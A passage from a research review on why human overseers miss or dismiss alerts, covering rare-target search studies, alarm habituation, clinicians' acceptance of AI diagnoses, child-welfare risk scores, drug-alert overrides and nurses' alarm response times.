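| Strict | 67% | 0.2% | 3.3 |

The hurried and strict searchers miss the same number of weapons, but only the strict one almost stops raising false alarms. Scoring whole bags would make the hurried searcher seem less sensitive than before, although she judges each item just as well. Someone who became a little stricter and a little more hurried could show no change in d′. A steady d′ therefore does not prove that people inspected everything, so the timing data are also needed.

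Using a strict item criterion is categorising in this sense, because the person looks at each item and classes it as harmless unless the evidence is strong. The quitting threshold corresponds only roughly to filtering, because although both leave some items uninspected, a person who quits early skips whatever comes last, while a person who filters rejects items by a surface feature.

An alert also differs from a knife hidden in a bag because the system has already pointed the alert out. The data behind the alert is the closest equivalent to the bag, since an analyst who opens the alert has to search those records for signs of an attack and decide when to stop. If true alerts are rare, the prevalence effect suggests that the analyst will judge fewer records suspicious and close the alert sooner.

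### What eye movements add

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews eye-tracking experiments in which people looked at fewer objects per trial when targets were rarer. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, radiologists never look at the area around more than a third of the cancers they miss. In that paper, giving people feedback about their eye movements did not improve their searches.

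People miss rare targets partly because they don't look at them, but even when they look directly at one, they are more likely to reject it than if it were common. Gaze data therefore support both of Wolfe and Van Wert's settings. They are an imperfect guide to either, because a person can notice something at the edge of vision without turning to it, or look straight at it and fail to recognise it.

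Researchers disagree about why people leave some items uninspected. In a widely used model of search, described in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, the brain first rates all the items in parallel, partly by how much they resemble the target. The person then inspects them one at a time, starting with the highest rated. One explanation is that people skip a rare target because they stop searching before they reach it. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) argues instead that, in moving displays, people skip the target because its rating is below the threshold for attracting attention. If so, the loss is closer to true filtering, because people would be passing over items based on their superficial appearance.

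### Guesses and slips

Some answers are not based on evidence about the item. *Prevalence based decisions undermine visual search* (2013) found that people reported targets faster when they expected them to be common, and gave a similar pattern of answers in an experiment with no targets. When a search was inconclusive, they seem to have guessed from the expected base rate.

This kind of guessing may depend on having to answer every time. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* studied people who watched for targets without separate trials, and found that the rarity of targets did not affect their false alarms. It attributes this to people not having to decide whether each scene contained a target, which gave them fewer occasions to guess. A control-room display resembles this continuous task, while a queue in which an analyst must close or escalate every alert is more like the version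 with separate trials.

People can also recognise a target but press the wrong key. In simple searches with rare targets, they often catch such mistakes if the experimenter lets them correct their last answer. An overseer who has pressed "dismiss" fifty times in a row could make the same slip, and an undo button would then prevent some misses. It would not prevent all of them, because neither slowing people down nor letting them correct themselves removed the prevalence effect in harder baggage searches.

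### Searchers whose minds wander

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the effect to inattention. Participants searched online for a letter T of a particular colour among Ls. The target appeared in 10% of the 1,420 trials for one group and 50% for the other, and the analysis covered 60 people. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

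People missed more targets and raised more false alarms when their minds had wandered. This pattern fits a loss of sensitivity rather than a stricter criterion, which would have reduced false alarms. In most of the statistical models that Dewis and colleagues compared, target prevalence added little to predictions that already took into account whether someone's mind had wandered.

Mind wandering is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rare targets made people answer "absent" faster, but mind wandering made them answer more slowly, so it cannot be why people give up sooner when targets are rare. If mind wandering caused most of the misses, sensitivity should also fall when targets are rare, but it hardly changed in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues. The experiment also relied on people's own reports of mind wandering and did not control when it happened. Dewis and colleagues themselves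 conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect as well.

A supervisor might reduce an overseer's mind wandering with shorter shifts or more varied work, but neither would do much for an attentive overseer who has reasonably learned to expect nothing.

### How feedback moves the criterion

People in laboratory searches often learn after every trial whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback makes the prevalence effect larger, increasing the shift in criterion by about one standard deviation compared with no feedback, though the estimate is imprecise. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that "absent" was correct, so people keep learning how rare the targets are. Feedback summarised at the end of a block of trials had no clear effect, but all the evidence on it came from one publication.

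Without feedback, people sometimes shift in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe work by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time, such as faces that ranged from harmless to threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous ones threatening, an effect known as prevalence-induced concept change. Lyu and colleagues later produced either this widening or the usual strictness, depending on whether people received feedback. In most applied searches, however, withholding feedback only removed the strictness.

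Overseers at work tend to hear more about their false alarms than their misses. A senior colleague may tell an analyst that an escalated alert was harmless, but a wrongly dismissed alert may not come to light for months. In a mammogram task by Kunar and colleagues, exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the usual pattern and made people too ready to report cancer. Feedback only about false alarms might make an analyst too reluctant to escalate alerts, though the experiment did not test this.

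### Planted targets and retraining

If people miss targets because they expect so few, one remedy is to show them more. Airports do this by inserting artificial images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If one bag in 1,000 contains a real weapon and the airport adds an image to one in 50, the prevalence that screeners experience rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%.

How much this helps depends on how the criterion changes with prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship, in which each percentage point of prevalence moved the criterion by about 0.05 standard deviations. At that rate, two extra percentage points would recover only about 0.1 of the 1.8 standard deviations lost. But most of their data came from prevalences of 2–5%, and *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports a logarithmic relationship, in which a small increase matters more when targets are extremely rare.

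Retraining can produce a bigger change. In two experiments in *Curing the prevalence effect in visual search*, people searched simulated bags for guns and knives. In the first, short bursts of common targets interrupted long periods of rare ones. People relaxed their criterion for reporting a target during each burst but tightened it as quickly afterwards. The second experiment gave full feedback during 40-trial bursts and none in between, which worked better. Wolfe and colleagues also cite a 2007 experiment in which a burst of common targets with feedback reduced the prevalence effect.

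Caruso and colleagues suggest that people in such experiments use the bursts to estimate how common targets are, and apply that estimate to the periods without feedback. The remedy therefore works by making them overestimate the base rate. This loosens their criterion, which raises false alarms as well as hits. That trade-off may be worthwhile at an airport, where a false alarm means searching a bag by hand, but less so for a security team that already has too many alerts to investigate.

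Giving people false feedback has a similar effect. In an experiment by Schwark and colleagues, people became more willing to report targets after the experimenters told them that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) also reports benefits from both false feedback and motivation. Motivating people would be easier to defend in a workplace than deceiving them.

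Planted targets have practical limits too. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, says that showing planted images in short bursts works as well as scattering them at random, but warns that it may not yet be possible to make the images realistic enough to change people's sense of how common threats are. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each scan.

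Planted alerts would also take time that a busy team may not have. If a centre added 20 a day and each took five minutes to check, analysts would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day on attacks that did not exist. They might also come to recognise the planted alerts, and so learn little about real attacks from the exercise.

### Repeated warnings

When targets are rare, people also see long runs of trials without one. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, treat the rarity and the runs as separate possible causes of the prevalence effect. Alerts add another kind of repetition because the message itself recurs. For example, a browser's warning about an untrusted website looks much the same each time it appears.

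People who habituate to a warning's repeated appearance perceive it less thoroughly, which is a loss at an early stage of processing. A strict criterion instead reflects what they believe about the warning. At work the two usually develop together, because someone who has seen a warning many times has usually also found that ignoring it did no harm.

Changing a warning's colour or layout without changing its accuracy can help to separate the effects of habituation from those of belief about accuracy, because the change should counteract only habituation. Habituation could also spread between messages that look alike. A person who dismisses dozens of software notifications a day might respond weakly to a security warning in the same style, even on first seeing it. Belief about accuracy could spread too, but only if the person thought both messages came from the same unreliable source.

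People may look at a familiar warning for less time because they have stopped reading it, or because familiar text takes less time to read. Weaker activity in the visual parts of the brain could also have either cause. A more direct test of whether people still read the warning is to change something important in it, such as the name of the website, and see whether they notice.

### Alarms that people do not hear

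Inattentional deafness is a failure to notice a clearly audible sound because attention is on something else. A pilot struggling to land in a strong crosswind, for example, might not notice a landing-gear alarm that she would hear at once in level flight. The theory of perceptual load would predict this if vision and hearing share perceptual capacity.

A pilot who does not report an alarm may still have heard it. She may have forgotten it, judged it less urgent than the landing, or been too busy to mention it. An experimenter can make forgetting less likely by asking immediately, and can remove the judgement about urgency by telling pilots to press a button for every alarm. But pressing a button is another task, and a pilot who is too busy to do it will appear not to have heard the alarm.

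Recordings of the brain's electrical activity avoid this problem because they need no answer from the pilot. If the first response to the sound, within about a tenth of a second, is weaker for missed alarms than for reported ones, the loss probably began in hearing. A normal early response followed by a weak later one would suggest that the brain registered the sound but the pilot did not recognise it or act on it. However, a weak average response would not show that the pilot failed to hear any particular alarm.

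Reaction times can sometimes give similar evidence without brain recordings. They showed that Song and Wolfe's drivers heard the warning beeps, so the drivers' failure to benefit from the beeps arose after they had perceived them.

### Alarms that the operator already expects

Sometimes an overseer does not react to an alarm because it adds nothing to what they know. In information theory, an event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. If an operator has been watching a tank fill and is 90% sure that its alarm is about to sound, the alarm carries only 0.15 bits. For an operator who thought there was a 1% chance, the same alarm carries 6.6 bits.

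Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, tested whether a system could detect from an operator's gaze that the operator expects an alarm. They point out that operators often react twice to an expected alarm, first when they see it coming and again when they have to acknowledge it by hand. In their design, gaze-based acknowledgement, the system acknowledges the expected alarm for the operator and makes it less intrusive.

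Twenty-four engineering students watched clips of a simulated plant and clicked on any reading that they thought would set off an alarm within four seconds. Meanwhile, they had to keep the water in a tank between two levels. A normal alarm highlighted the reading in yellow and sounded a chime. If the student had looked at the reading at least twice between four seconds and one second before the alarm, the system could replace this with a silent yellow outline. It also required a sign that the alarm was foreseeable, and the researchers tried three:

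- The reading was already close to its limit.
- A curve fitted to the past 15 seconds predicted that it would cross the limit.
- The reading had been fluctuating widely, which tends to attract attention.

Gaze was related to expectation. The odds that a student had correctly predicted the alarm were nearly four times as high when the system acknowledged it as when it did not. Students preferred the quieter alarms but controlled the water level no better with them. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the tank task took up too much of the students' attention, since students failed to predict the alarm in 65% of trials and the system acknowledged only a minority of alarms.

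The experiment could not measure sensitivity or the criterion, because every trial contained an alarm and a student could make a false prediction about any of several readings. It is also unclear why students looked at particular readings. They acknowledged fluctuating readings most often but did not predict those alarms any better than others, so they may have looked because the fluctuations puzzled them.

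The evidence that each sign suited a particular kind of reading is also weak. *Using Eye-tracking to Acknowledge Attended Alarms* (Herdt, 2021), the thesis behind the article, reported more acknowledgements where the sign matched the behaviour of the reading. The article, however, reports that the expected pattern was not apparent.

An operator who expects an alarm and does not react to it has not missed any information. But a system that treats every look as a sign of understanding could silence an alarm when a confused operator needs it.

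## Studies of alerts that confirm or contradict the reviewer's own view

An overseer can doubt an alert because of experience with the system, for example when a monitor's alarms are usually false. The experiments on unreliable alarms varied this experience. An overseer can also doubt an alert because of a belief about the particular case. For example, a nurse who has just seen a patient sitting up and chatting will doubt a cardiac-arrest alarm from even the best monitor.

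Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, combines the two:

odds that the event is real = odds before the alert × (H ÷ F)

The detector's hit rate H divided by its false-alarm rate F measures how strong the alert is as evidence. The odds before the alert express what the overseer already believes about the case. For a monitor as good as the smoke detector in the opening example, H ÷ F is about 20. If the nurse thought there was a 1% chance of a cardiac arrest, the alarm should raise her estimate to about 17%. If she thought the chance was 50%, the alarm should raise her estimate to 95%. She can therefore respond differently to identical alarms without changing her opinion of the monitor.

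Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and accept information that fits an existing belief and to disregard information that doesn't. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype of the person it concerns. In both cases the reviewer must know at least the conclusion of the advice to tell whether it matches their view. Both are therefore closer to categorising than to filtering by source, although a reviewer may consider nothing beyond the conclusion.

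### Agreement with a first diagnosis

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental-health professionals and psychology students written cases with assessments and triage recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted recommendations more when they matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgement. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, describe the study's measure of acceptance as participants' own rating of how likely they were to accept the AI's prediction, which may differ from what they would do with a real patient.

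Bashkirova and Krpan interpret the result as confirmation bias, but some preference for matching advice is reasonable. Suppose a psychologist is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and the AI in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, they are both right 97% of the time, so the psychologist should trust matching advice more. When they disagree, the AI is right 69% of the time, so the psychologist should defer to it if both kinds of mistake are equally serious. If the accuracy figures were reversed, the psychologist should reject every contradictory recommendation. Rejecting contradictory advice is a bias only if the reviewer's own view is the weaker evidence, so a preference for matching advice doesn't by itself show bias.

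*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) discusses base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. This can weaken a reviewer's view of an alert. For example, a security analyst might be sure that a login from abroad is an attack because it looks like one, forgetting that nearly all such logins come from employees on holiday.

Agreement is also weaker evidence that the reviewer is right when the reviewer and the machine tend to make the same mistakes. Rosenbacke (2025), a doctoral thesis on clinicians and AI, distinguishes three kinds of error. In a true conflict error, the clinician is wrong and does not follow correct AI advice. In a false conflict error, the clinician is right but adopts a wrong diagnosis from the AI. In a false confirmation error, both are wrong and the AI's agreement reinforces the clinician's mistake.

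Rosbach and colleagues report that false confirmation accounted for two-thirds of the errors in Rosenbacke's experiment, in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Hardly any of the physicians revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. But a second opinion that agrees gives a doctor little reason to reconsider, so this result may reflect how often the doctors and the AI made the same errors more than how the doctors reasoned.

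### Clinicians who diagnosed first and then saw the AI's answer

To tell whether people reject advice too often, researchers need to know the correct answers and what each person thought beforehand. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* includes both. Ear specialists and trainees diagnosed images of the ear, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their own. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of those.

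| Clinicians | Disagreements with the AI | Accepted the AI's diagnosis | Correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 66% | 42% |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84% | 47% |
| Junior residents | 236 | 80% | 17% (calculated) |

Clinicians were right 96% of the time when they accepted the AI's diagnosis, but only 32% of the time when they rejected it. Every group was wrong more often than right when rejecting the advice, which suggests that clinicians gave their own views too much weight.

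Still, clinicians were more likely to reject the AI's answer when it was wrong. It was wrong in at least 32% of the cases where they rejected it, compared with 4% of those where they accepted it. They would not necessarily have done better by always accepting it. Clinicians were right in 33 of the 104 cases where they rejected the AI's answer. The AI could have been right in all of the other 71, but both may have been wrong in some of those.

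*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors who examined patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 8% of decisions, the doctors changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one after seeing correct AI advice. In 16%, they disregarded correct advice and gave a wrong diagnosis. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after seeing correct advice.

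Some of those disregarded suggestions had agreed with the examiner. Experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after the AI had agreed with the correct one. This also happened in the ear study, where 33 of the 46 correct diagnoses that became wrong had matched the AI's. Confirmation bias cannot explain why someone would abandon a view that the AI has just confirmed. People may change their minds when they look at a difficult image again. Without a comparison group that judges every image twice and never sees the AI's answer, researchers cannot tell how many changes the advice caused.

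### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Many judgements are a matter of degree, so a reviewer can move part of the way towards the machine's answer. Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 pathology staff, of whom 25 were pathologists and most had at least 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an estimate from a real AI model. Experts had annotated the cells, so the correct percentages were known.

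The researchers concentrated on cases where the final estimate was wrong by more than five percentage points and the person's first estimate and the AI's were both too high or both too low. For each extra point between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's. A pathologist who always gave 39% of the weight to the AI's estimate and 61% to her own first estimate would produce the same result, however far apart the two were, so this does not by itself show confirmation bias.

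Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and compared the weights in two sets of cases. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the person's first one, and both were wrong in the same direction, the weights were 0.60 for the AI's estimate and 0.25 for the person's own. When the two estimates were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. People were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their first one (3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.2).

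The researchers' choice of cases may have produced some of this difference in weights. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 70%, and 70% is correct. The analysis leaves her answer out if she moves to 70%, because it is then right, but includes it if she stays at 40%. Leaving out cases where people accepted surprising but correct advice makes them look more stubborn than they were. This bias does not arise when the AI's estimate is close to the person's first estimate, because the analysis included those cases only if the AI was wrong.

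A simpler measure is how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% scores 0.5. The average was 0.55 when the AI's estimate was close to the person's first estimate and 0.49 when it was not. The difference is small and comes from the same selected cases.

People's average movement towards the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 across all cases when they had a ten-second timer. Rosbach and colleagues had expected hurried people to hold on to their first views instead. They suggest that time pressure led people to fall back on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without looking for other information. However, the screen also began to blur the tissue after seven and a half seconds, so people had less evidence of their own and may have had good reason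 to give the AI more weight.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer's belief about a case may come from a stereotype rather than from knowledge of the case. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some and from a human expert for others. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiments showed no sign of automation bias.

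The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened with both human and algorithmic advice, so the effect does not seem specific to algorithms. A later study in the same series, with civil servants, did not reproduce the pattern, so it is unclear how common it is among the officials who would use such advice.

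This kind of experiment can reveal bias even when nobody knows how well the teacher will perform. The researchers changed only the teacher's background, so any difference in how people treated the prediction must come from that background.

People can also reproduce a machine's bias without being selective. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 528 people in the United States reviewed applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in the recommendations, even when that bias was moderate. Accepting every recommendation would produce the same pattern, so to detect selective adherence, researchers have to compare how often people accept advice that fits the stereotype with how often they accept equally good advice that goes against it.

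### Child-welfare workers and wrong risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided evidence from real decisions. Call workers there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that used administrative records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. For some time, the software wrongly entered zeros for some records, which made some scores wrong.

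De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the tool's scores and compared them with workers' decisions on 11,802 reports. Workers overrode the tool by not investigating 34% of all the reports it labelled mandatory, and 43% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

Workers were better at catching reports that the system had scored too low than at rejecting its false alarms, the reports it had scored too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. They did not clearly compensate for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

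A "correct" score is the one the tool would have given without the fault, and even that score might be wrong about a child's risk. Social workers' visits provide some independent support for the call workers' decisions. Among the families they visited whose displayed scores were 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores and for 15% of the others. But nobody visited the families whose reports the call workers had screened out, so the study has no count of the children the call workers missed.

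The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. Reports that the tool wrongly rated high-risk were usually less worrying than those it rightly rated high-risk, and workers could learn this from the call. So they might have investigated fewer of the wrongly rated reports even without seeing a score. They could also look at the original records, which still held the correct information.

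The case is therefore good evidence that independent information protects against machine errors, but weaker evidence about prior beliefs, because De-Arteaga and colleagues had no record of what workers thought before they saw the score. A worker might have doubted a score because of what the caller had said, or might have been surprised by it and then cross-checked it against the records.

The contrast with the ear study fits the earlier arithmetic. The clinicians judged the same images as the AI and were usually wrong when they rejected its answer. The call workers had information that the faulty score left out, so their disagreement with it was more likely to be useful. They had also learned the job before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start afterwards would be as good at correcting it.

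### Why the order of judgement and alert matters

If a reviewer sees the machine's answer first and agrees with it, researchers cannot easily tell why. The reviewer may have reached the same conclusion independently, found the answer persuasive, or accepted it to save time. Asking for the reviewer's judgement first shows what they believed and whether the machine's answer changed their mind.

But asking people for their own answer first may make them reluctant to change it, which Rosbach and colleagues call commitment bias. Their two-week gap may have weakened this effect, but it also meant that the pathologist's second estimate might have differed from her first even without the AI. The first estimate is therefore an imperfect record of what she believed when she saw the advice.

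*Who Goes First?*, a study of clinical imaging by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), describes the order in which people see AI output as a critical design choice. An experiment could measure the effect of this order by giving everyone the same cases and advice, and randomly assigning some people to judge first and others to see the AI's answer first.

Overseers at work rarely write down an opinion before an alert arrives. A nurse may have a firm view of a patient she has just examined but none of a patient she has not yet met. Experiments that make everyone commit to an answer before the alert may therefore overstate how often overseers reject alerts because of a prior view.

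### Separating disbelief from failure to read

Health Education England, a body responsible for training health service staff, defines "rejection bias" as rejecting AI recommendations "without due consideration" when they contradict clinical intuition. A final decision cannot show whether the clinician gave the recommendation due consideration, and neither can a count of unanswered alerts.

Asking people what influenced them helps only a little, because their answers are hard to verify. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, some clinicians said that AI information which matched their treatment plan made them more confident in that plan. In many other cases, clinicians agreed with the information afterwards but denied that it had influenced them, and they may have been right. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) develops measures of AI influence that go beyond how often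 people agree with the AI.

Planting errors in the advice gives researchers more control. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: unaided, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI. To see whether the radiologists would follow altered advice, the researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category of suspicion.

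An experiment would also need to vary the strength of the evidence behind each alert, independently of whether the alert matched the reviewer's view, to separate disbelief from failure to read. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 alerts that contradict their view, 50 with strong evidence and 50 with weak evidence. Someone who reads only the conclusions might accept 5 of each, while a sceptic who reads the evidence might accept 19 of the strong ones and 1 of the weak ones. Their overall acceptance rates, 10% and 20%, would not show which of them had read the evidence.

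A reviewer who reads everything but refuses to change their mind could also accept 5 of each. Eye-tracking, a record of what they opened, or a memory test for a detail that appeared only in the evidence could distinguish this reviewer from one who reads only the conclusion.

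## Records of responses in hospitals and air traffic control

Hospitals and air traffic control centres keep records of their alerts, and some researchers have added video. These records cover professionals doing their normal work over months or years, with real events occurring at their natural frequency. But the alerts were not assigned at random, and in most cases nobody knows for certain which were true.

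### Drug-safety alerts and overrides

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may interrupt with an alert, for example that the patient is allergic to the drug or takes another that interacts with it. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues for the usual figure that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts.

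Overriding an alert can be the right decision, because the doctor often has information that is not in the software's database. For example, a patient may have taken two interacting drugs together for years, with regular blood tests and no trouble. The alert correctly identifies the interaction, but the doctor has no reason to change the treatment. Ancker and colleagues write that many overrides are justified, although clinicians have also overridden important alerts, with serious and even fatal results.

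The override rate is a poor measure of performance. If 5% of alerts call for a change of prescription, a doctor who makes exactly those changes will override the other 95%, which is near the top of the published range.

Judging whether an override was appropriate requires reading the patient's chart. Ancker and colleagues describe a study by Miller and colleagues that did this for interactions with the blood thinner warfarin. Expert reviewers judged which overrides were inappropriate, and the only factor associated with these was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of harm from excessive alerts than any override rate. However, patients who set off several alerts at once are probably taking many drugs, so their doctors may have made more mistakes because the cases were harder.

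Override rates can also fall without any change in how people treat alerts. At one children's hospital, pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards, so the share they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%. Removing the alerts could produce that increase by itself. If pharmacists accept 7 alerts in 100 and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, they will accept 7 of the remaining 50, which is 14%.

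### Overload and desensitisation in primary care

Ancker and colleagues investigated whether overload or desensitisation causes "alert fatigue". They define overload as receiving too much information to sort the relevant alerts from the irrelevant ones. Desensitisation is close to habituation. A clinic could reduce overload by cutting uninformative alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

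The researchers analysed the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

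The researchers could not judge by hand which of more than a million alerts were informative, so they counted repeats instead. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received for the same patient in the same year. For the median clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats.

The results partly supported overload:

- Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 16% of them, compared with 27% for the rest. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% fall in acceptance.
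- Clinicians with a higher share of repeats than the median accepted 17% of reminders, compared with 25% for the rest. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats went with a 10% fall.
- The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

The 30% fall is relative, so a clinician who accepts 25% of reminders at three per visit would accept 17.5% at four, or 0.75 reminders per visit compared with 0.70. Clinicians may have had time to act on about the same number of reminders at each visit, however many appeared. They could have read all of them and chosen the most important, so a falling acceptance rate does not show that they had stopped reading.

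Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted a larger share of their reminders. This does not fit the overload explanation, since extra alerts of any kind should add to the load. Ancker and colleagues suspect that the result reflects an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take. A similar difference could also have contributed to the results that support the overload explanation.

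Clinicians overrode 99.9% of repeated drug alerts when they had overridden the original, and 58% when they had accepted it. The 99.9% could as easily reflect a remembered decision as a reflex, because a good reason to override an alert will often still apply when the alert repeats. Researchers could separate the two by looking at repeats that followed a relevant change, such as a new test result showing kidney damage. Doctors who still read the alerts should override fewer of those.

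To test desensitisation, the researchers followed six new reminders and looked for an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. Only one, a flu-vaccination reminder for patients over 65, showed this pattern, probably because patients seen later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined. The remaining three showed no clear pattern.

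This is weak evidence against desensitisation. Six reminders are few, and the median clinician was already receiving over 4,000 reminders a year in the same system, so clinicians may have habituated to the format long before the new reminders appeared. Ancker and colleagues accept that heavy exposure could have hidden an effect. They also cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which clinicians' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

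Acceptance of alerts also varies by profession. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians accepted 0.2%, and the gap remained after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or they may defer to the software because they have less training in pharmacology. They seem to need less evidence to accept an alert, but it is impossible to tell which group judged alerts better without knowing which alerts were correct.

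More recent work tends to favour overload as the explanation but tests it less directly. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Slight and colleagues in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The review attributes such results to a shift from analytical to intuitive thinking and credits this model to Ancker and colleagues. However, their 2017 study tested only overload and desensitisation, and an override does not show how carefully someone considered the alert.

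### Nurses' responses on video

Video records when a nurse reaches the patient, which an alarm log alone cannot do. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) put up to six cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital. They recorded 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Trained assistants and then a physician reviewed the alarms, classing an alarm as actionable if it was correct and either led to treatment or a consultation or should have.

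Few alarms were actionable. In intensive care, 76% of alarms about a patient's condition were correct but only 13% were actionable. On the ward, 39% were correct and 1% were actionable. Of the heart-rate alarms in intensive care, 95% were correct and 1% were actionable, so nearly all were nuisance alerts rather than false ones.

The researchers then timed responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They counted a response when the nurse entered or looked in through a door or window. They grouped the alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

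| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Alarms timed | Half answered within | 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

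In intensive care, responses became slower as non-actionable alarms increased, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. The ward results are less clear. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, nurses answered half of the next alarms as quickly as before, but took about an hour to answer some of the others. If nurses had become less responsive in general, their typical response should have slowed too. A single long absence could explain much of the pattern, because it delays the response to every alarm that sounds before the nurse returns.

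A nurse's workload could also cause both the earlier alarms and the slow responses. If a nurse spends an hour with a very sick child, a sensor that has slipped off another child's foot could keep setting off alarms because nobody has reattached it, and the nurse would be slow to answer the next one. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for such factors and described the work as exploratory.

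A larger 2017 study by the same group, covering 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video on one unit, did adjust for them. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer made a difference to response time, but several other factors did.

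| Nurses answered faster when | Response time | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min |
| The nurse had only one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min |
| The nurse had less than a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min |
| The child was under the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min |
| An earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
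| No family member was in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min |

The 2015 result may therefore have come partly from workload or differences between patients. The second study took place on a medical unit, so the question remains open for intensive care, where the first study found its clearest effect.

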